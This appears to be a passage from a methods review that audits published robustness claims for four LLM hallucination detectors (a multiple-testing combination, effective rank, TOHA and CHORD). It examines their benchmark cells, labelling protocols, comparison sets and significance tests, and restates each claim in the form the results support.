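Suppose a draft based on these 12 cells contains the sentence: "Semantic entropy is robust, consistently ranking best or second best across models, datasets and evaluation protocols." This is false, because semantic entropy ranks third, fourth or fifth in four of the cells. The same results support three weaker statements, listed from strongest to weakest.

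1. "With labels from an LLM judge, semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of six detectors in all six cells, with a lead of 0.018 to 0.055."
2. "Under two labelling protocols, semantic entropy was within 0.05 of the best of six detectors in 10 of 12 cells. Its largest gap was 0.125, on Mistral's TriviaQA answers with ROUGE-L labels."
3. "Semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC of six detectors over 12 cells (0.751, against 0.731 for EigenScore), but was 0.125 behind the best in one of them."

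The first sentence makes a claim about every cell it covers, but only under one protocol. An author who also ran ROUGE-L has to report those results nearby and explain why the judge's labels are more trustworthy. The second sentence allows for failures but gives their number and the size of the worst one. The third describes no individual cell except the worst.

All three sentences use the past tense because they describe measured scores. Saying that the detector *is* near-best would require the upper limits of the gaps, because that claim is about its true AUROC. None of the sentences uses "robust", because the second and third report failures and the first is given without those limits.

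The comparison set has to stay in the sentence too, because adding the three length scores would change both figures in the second version.

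## Checking published claims of robustness

To count as robust, a detector must have a gap to best within the tolerance and an AUROC above the floor in every cell. The audits below compare published claims about four recent detectors with this definition. Each audit starts with the paper's own wording, examines the cells, labels and rivals, finds the largest gap, and ends with the strongest claim the results support. None of the four teams set a tolerance before their experiments, so the audits describe published tables and can't serve as tests of robustness.

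### Near-best among its own components

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) write in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* that their detector "performs the best or is comparable to the best case" across models and datasets, which is close to the wording "best or near-best".

The detector combines four older scores, each computed from 20 sampled answers. They are semantic entropy, a variant of it with a different way of grouping answers, word overlap among the samples, and "spectral eigenvalue", which treats the samples as a network linked by similarity and estimates how many clusters it has. The combination works like this:

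1. Collect calibration prompts that the model answers correctly, and compute the four scores for each.
2. For a new prompt, turn each score into a p-value: (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration prompts).
3. Sort the four p-values. Flag the prompt if the smallest is at most t/4, the second at most 2t/4, the third at most 3t/4, or the largest at most t.

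For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the theory gives a t of about 0.048. A prompt with p-values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.40 is flagged because the third smallest is below its cutoff of 0.036. Three moderately unusual scores are therefore enough to flag a prompt. In the experiments, however, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tuned t to produce 10% false alarms, so their theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the reported results.

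The main tests use four models on TriviaQA and CoQA. An appendix adds two models on two sets of arithmetic problems, SVAMP and GSM8K, for 12 cells in total. The comparison set contains only the four component scores. The table compares the combination with its strongest component, using the smallest calibration set for each dataset. Detection power is the share of hallucinated prompts that a detector flags when it also flags 10% of the correct ones.

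| | Combined detector | Spectral eigenvalue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cells won on AUROC | 6 | 6 |
| Average gap in AUROC | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Largest gap in AUROC | 0.019 | 0.029 |
| Cells won on detection power | 3 | 6 |
| Average gap in detection power | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Largest gap in detection power | 6.5 points | 7.4 points |

The combined detector has a slightly higher AUROC, but on average the single score catches more hallucinations at the chosen false-alarm rate. The paper's emphasis on "worst-case improvements" hides this, because it compares the combination with the worst component in each cell, which any detector that doesn't come last would beat.

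The largest AUROC gap comes from Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, where 253 correct prompts were left for testing. The upper limit of that gap is about 0.027 by the approximation used earlier, if the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5. The data therefore support a tolerance of 0.03 better than one of 0.02. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli repeated most tests ten times with different calibration prompts and report the spread. This is good practice, but the spread leaves out most of the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

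The labels are a bigger problem. A prompt counts as correct only if at least 18 of the 20 sampled answers have a ROUGE-L above 0.3. The detectors' scores appear to come from the same 20 answers, which ties the labels to the scores. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 15 times and "Lyon" five times. Whichever city is right, at least five answers are wrong, so the prompt is labeled as hallucinated. A detector that measures disagreement gives the prompt a high score, which counts as a correct detection.

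This probably explains part of the very high AUROCs. Semantic entropy scores 0.923 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA here, but 0.769 in *The Illusion of Progress*, which applies the same ROUGE-L threshold to a single answer. Drawing one more answer per prompt and labelling only that answer would remove the link. An LLM judge could then label the same answers as a second protocol, with little extra effort.

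Li, Magesh and Veeravalli acknowledge the weakness of ROUGE-L and suggest using an LLM judge in future work. They also report that another dataset, FactCHD, was difficult to use because too few of its prompts passed the ROUGE-L rule. Readers need to know about such datasets, because leaving them out favours datasets where the labelling rule seems to work.

The numbers support the claim that, with ROUGE-L labels for whole prompts, the combined detector's AUROC was within 0.02 of the best of its four component scores in all 12 cells. The plain average of the four p-values would be a useful extra baseline, since it would show whether the sorting rule improves on simple averaging.

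### Effective rank and three rivals that also pass

Wang and colleagues describe their effective-rank detector as "consistently outperforming or matching" strong baselines. Their 12 cells combine three models (Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B) with four question-answering datasets, including the biomedical dataset BioASQ. The table gives the gaps for all six detectors compared.

| Detector | Cells won | Average gap | Largest gap |
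|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 8 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| EigenScore | 1 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Semantic entropy | 1 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 2 | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| Self-evaluation | 0 | 0.062 | 0.139 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0 | 0.130 | 0.374 |

Effective rank is near-best in every cell at a tolerance of 0.02, and its lowest AUROC is 0.703. But EigenScore also passes at 0.02, and four of the six detectors pass at 0.03. The result reflects how similarly these four detectors perform in these cells as much as it reflects the quality of effective rank. Wang and colleagues call its performance on TriviaQA and BioASQ "dominant", but it leads the second-best detector there by at most 0.008. They don't give the number of test questions, so readers can't calculate whether such leads exceed sampling error.

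The ablation tables in the appendix show that the claim holds across different numbers of sampled answers but not at all temperatures. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15 and 20 sampled answers instead of ten. Over all 36 cells, effective rank comes first in 24 and is never more than 0.013 behind the best method. On Mistral, it ranks first on all four datasets at a temperature of 0.5, but at 0.1 it is 0.054 behind self-evaluation on Natural Questions, and at 2.0 it is 0.097 behind. The summary table in the main text slightly understates these gaps because it uses the best of four versions of effective rank for each dataset and temperature.

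A user chooses the sampling temperature, so this isn't a serious defect, but the claim has to include it.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports a sharp drop in effective rank's performance under judge labels. That result does not establish how this detector would perform under other labels, because the version tested there takes its score from a different layer and uses the score in the opposite direction.

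EigenScore may be a better guide to how effective rank would perform with judge labels. Wang and colleagues compute both from the same hidden-state vectors, and the two AUROCs differ by less than 0.01 in all 12 of their cells. In *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore was more than 0.05 behind the best detector in every zero-shot cell with judge labels. If effective rank is also close to EigenScore with judge labels, it would fail a tolerance of 0.05. Having a judge label the saved answers would test this.

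Wang and colleagues devote an appendix to the reliability of ROUGE-L. They compare it to keyword grading in a short-answer exam and conclude that it suits their data because the reference answers are short. They give a dozen worked examples but do not report how often ROUGE-L agrees with human labels. In one example, a model was asked who the temple of Vesta was built for, and some of its samples read "the goddess vesta". This has an F-score of exactly 0.5 against the reference "Vesta" and just passes, while "The Roman goddess Vesta" would score 0.4 and fail.

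Another example is a question about which genes affect a patient's response to warfarin, a blood thinner. The reference lists 12 genes, and the model named two of them, joined by "and". If each gene counts as a separate acceptable answer, the model's answer also passes, with a score of exactly 0.5.

Wang and colleagues recommend stronger labels for long answers. They also seem to have kept the direction of each score fixed, because length-normalised entropy has an AUROC of 0.470, below chance, in one cell. Their evidence supports the claim that, with ROUGE-L labels and a sampling temperature of 1.0, effective rank had the highest AUROC of six detectors in 8 of 12 cells and was never more than 0.013 behind the best detector.

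### A different labelling protocol for each dataset

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) proposes TOHA, which detects hallucinations in answers based on supplied documents. The researchers write that it "consistently matches or exceeds state-of-the-art performance across multiple benchmarks".

TOHA uses attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them. TOHA finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, and divides that length by the number of answer tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first attends to a prompt token with weight 0.9, and the second attends to any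 prompt token with weight at most 0.2 but to the first answer token with weight 0.7. The shortest links have lengths 0.1 and 0.3, so the score is 0.4/2 = 0.2. An answer with weaker ties to the prompt gets a higher score.

TOHA averages over at most ten of a model's hundreds of attention heads, choosing those that best separate hallucinated from correct answers in a small labelled set. Bazarova and colleagues call the method training-free, but in their main tests it uses 100 labelled answers. They also tried a version without labels, which uses the four heads that copy tokens most strongly. They call this version highly competitive, although it is 0.09 behind the best detector on Mistral's CoQA answers.

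Five models and five datasets give 21 cells, because two of the models have no results on the two RAGTruth datasets. The labels vary more than in most papers, but each dataset has only one kind:

| Dataset | How answers get their labels | Cells | TOHA's average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO and CNN/DM (parts of RAGTruth) | human annotators | 6 | 0.63 |
| CoQA and SQuAD | ROUGE-L and word matching, then GPT-4o | 10 | 0.87 |
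| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | GPT-4o | 5 | 0.67 |

The protocol and the dataset change together, so the table can't show which of them causes the differences. Good results in every row also aren't evidence that the detector would do well if one dataset's labels changed.

TOHA does best on CoQA and SQuAD, so their labelling procedure is especially worth checking. An answer counts as correct only if its ROUGE-L with the reference is 1, meaning that it has the same words. It counts as a hallucination only if its ROUGE-L is at most 0.3, it doesn't contain the reference, and GPT-4o confirms the label. The test leaves out everything in between. This removes many doubtful labels, but also many ordinary answers. If the reference is "Jane Austen", for example, the answer "Jane Austen wrote it" scores 0.67 and is excluded.

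On SQuAD, the prompt asks for "a brief but complete sentence", but the references are mostly short phrases. A correct answer therefore usually stays in the test only if the model gave a bare phrase instead of the requested sentence. Hallucinated answers can be full sentences, so answer length alone might separate the two groups well. Bazarova and colleagues include no length baseline to check this.

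The comparison set is otherwise broad, with eight competing methods and, for one model, a probe trained on 100 labelled answers. In the main tables, SelfCheckGPT uses only one extra sample and two other sampling methods use five, to keep computing requirements comparable. An appendix reports results for all three with 20 samples each.

| Rivals | Cells won or tied | Cells with a gap of at most 0.05 | Largest gap |
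|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling methods with 1 or 5 samples | 15 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 0.07 |
| Sampling methods with 20 samples | 13 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 0.11 |

The gap of 0.11 is on Llama-3.1-8B's CoQA answers, where SelfCheckGPT scores 0.95 and TOHA 0.84. TOHA's lowest AUROC is 0.56, on news summaries, so it also falls below a floor of 0.65. Another obvious method to compare for this task is an LLM judge that reads the document. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, such a judge scored 0.825. TOHA scores 0.65 to 0.76 on that dataset, though for answers from fewer models.

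Bazarova and colleagues report that TOHA's lead over every rival is statistically significant, with p-values as low as 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. That is 2/2²¹, the smallest p-value their test can produce with 21 cells, so the test treats all 21 as independent, even though they come from only five datasets. With five independent results, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/2⁵, or about 0.06, and no lead could be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

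The average ranks in the same analysis are consistent with using the few-sample versions of the rival methods. Against SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples, TOHA wins 13 cells, loses 7 and ties one. Repeating the test on the printed figures gives a p-value of about 0.13, so TOHA's lead over that version isn't significant even if all the cells are treated as independent. TOHA's speed is a more convincing advantage, since it runs about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT does with a single extra sample.

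The evidence supports the modest claim that TOHA, using 100 labelled answers to select attention heads, was within 0.05 of the best of nine detectors in 18 of 21 cells and never more than 0.11 behind.

### First in all 56 cells

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results of the four. Its detector, also called CHORD, has the highest AUROC in all 56 combinations of eight models and seven datasets. The datasets cover question answering, arithmetic, code and tool use.

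A probe trained on one model's hidden states usually fails on another's, a well-known problem that CHORD is designed to fix. It takes the hidden-state vectors for three tokens near the end of the answer from three middle layers, converts them to a common number of dimensions, and cuts each into 64 blocks. Each answer becomes a network of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 nodes, and the classifier learns from the relations between nodes, such as their similarity and distance apart. Training repeatedly holds out one of the source models and favours updates that also improve results on the held-out model.

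A preliminary experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that relations may transfer between models better than raw hidden states do. They trained a simple classifier on one model and tested it on another. Its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.52, about chance, when it used raw hidden states, and about 0.69 to 0.73 when it used fixed, hand-designed relations between the same kinds of node.

For the main results, the researchers trained CHORD on two of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested it on the third. CHORD averages 0.804, compared with 0.715 for the next-best method, InterrogateLLM, which needs no training. The smallest leads visible in the tables are on MBPP, a set of programming tasks, where CHORD beats the next-best method by 0.028 to 0.065.

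A gap of zero in 56 cells satisfies any tolerance, and every AUROC meets a minimum of 0.65. Whether the robustness claim holds therefore depends on the comparison set, the number of independent cells and the labels.

The set contains ten rivals, but four are probes that also had to train on other model families. They average 0.50 to 0.52, so they had little chance of changing the result. Training them this way is fair for the question Deng and colleagues ask, which is what to do when nobody has labelled the new model's answers. A user with such labels would train an ordinary probe. In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA averages 0.810 on question answering for Llama-3.1-8B after training on that model's own answers. CHORD averages 0.802 for the same model on its four question-answering datasets. The datasets differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that CHORD does about as well without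 labels from the model as a simple probe does with them. That would be a good result, but it would not show that CHORD is the best detector available.

Deng and colleagues also tested CHORD without its new parts. Its average falls to 0.708 without the attention to relations and to 0.727 without the special training. The 0.708 is slightly below InterrogateLLM's average, so both parts seem to be needed.

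The 56 cells contain only three model families. If these were a random draw from all families, passing on all three would be compatible with failure in up to 63% of families, at 95% confidence. The held-out family also wasn't fully held out. According to the appendix, the researchers chose the numbers of tokens, layers and blocks by running CHORD under the same protocol as the main experiments, so they apparently saw results on the test families first. Performance levels off around the chosen values, so the effect of this tuning is probably much smaller than the average lead of 0.089.

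The same LLM judge protocol labels both the training and test data, and it counts an explicit refusal as truthful. Santilli and colleagues showed with probes that a trained detector can learn the biases of its labels. CHORD could have learned the judge's mistakes from two families and scored well by repeating them on the third. InterrogateLLM doesn't train on the labels, so it doesn't have this advantage.

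Deng and colleagues are careful about most of these limits, warning, for instance, that their experiments don't test a new model and a new dataset at the same time. The table supports the following claim: "With labels from one LLM judge, CHORD had the highest AUROC of 11 detectors in all 56 cells when no detector had trained on the target model's family."

### Robust labels and robust detectors

Authors who worry about their labels often show that the labels are reliable, meaning that the verdicts on the answers stay nearly the same when the judge, the prompt or the annotator changes. This does not show that the detector is robust to the labelling protocol. For that, its gap to best must stay small when the verdicts change.

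Bazarova and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels with five prompts. Three team members labelled about 100 answers from each dataset, and the researchers kept only the answers on which all three agreed. On CoQA, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the prompt. Bazarova and colleagues conclude that their labels are robust to the prompt's wording, but a difference of 12 percentage points is large, especially since they had already removed the answers on which people disagreed. They give no accuracy figures for XSum, where GPT-4o provides the only labels. The check also contains no detector scores, so it can't show whether TOHA's position would change with the prompt.

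A detector's AUROC can change substantially even when two judges agree on most labels. Suppose one judge labels 100 answers as hallucinated and 100 as correct, and a second judge agrees on 95% of them but moves five answers from each class to the other. The 95 answers that stay in each class form 95 × 95 = 9,025 of the 10,000 pairs under either judge. The other 975 pairs can all change, so a detector's AUROC can rise or fall by as much as 0.0975. If one detector gains that much and another loses as much, the gap between them changes by 0.195. This is an extreme case, because the detectors must give their highest and lowest scores to exactly the disputed answers. Still, 95% agreement alone doesn't guarantee that a ranking will hold or that a gap will stay within 0.02.

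By contrast, using labels from dissenting annotators hardly changed any detector's F1 in Chen and colleagues' tests on TRIVIA+. Unstable labels also don't always mean that the judge is unreliable. GPT-5.4's verdicts changed when Valjakka and colleagues asked it to apply a different criterion.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trains its detectors on an LLM judge's labels, and the researchers note that such a detector could learn the judge's habits instead of recognising false answers. To check the labels, they ran the judge on 2,000 answers from TruthfulQA, which comes with human verdicts. The judge agreed with people on 95.3% of the 1,853 answers that remained after a second look. It marked 952 as incorrect, including 83 that people had labelled correct. The agreement rate implies that it marked only four or five answers as correct that people had labelled incorrect. If errors like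 these were unrelated to the detectors' scores, they would shrink the gaps between detectors by only about 9%.

The second look makes the judge seem somewhat better than it is. The researchers discarded 147 of the 2,000 answers because the judge called them hallucinated at first but not on the second look. If every discarded answer counted as an error, agreement would fall from 95.3% to about 88%. The researchers also note that the 95.3% applies only to this check on TruthfulQA, since they had no human labels for their own models' answers.

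The study re-evaluates the detectors with labels from a second judge and with labels based on retrieved evidence. Judges share errors, so the evidence-based labels are more likely to provide a separate test. To support a near-best claim, the study needs to report not only the detector's AUROC under each new set of labels but also how far it is from the best detector's.

None of the main results in the four audits includes this test, which applies two labelling protocols to the same answers. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a floor of 0.65, three of the four detectors pass on the measured figures, each under the single protocol used in its paper.

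| Detector | Cells | Labels | Cells won | Largest gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple testing | 12 | ROUGE-L, for whole prompts | 6 | 0.019 | Near-best among its own components; labels tied to the scores |
| Effective rank | 12 | ROUGE-L, at least 0.5 | 8 | 0.012 | Near-best at a temperature of 1.0; three rivals also pass |
| TOHA | 21 | one protocol per dataset | 13, including ties | 0.11 | Not near-best in every cell; often best, and fast |
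| CHORD | 56 | one LLM judge | 56 | 0 | Best when nobody has labels from the target model's family; may share the judge's biases |
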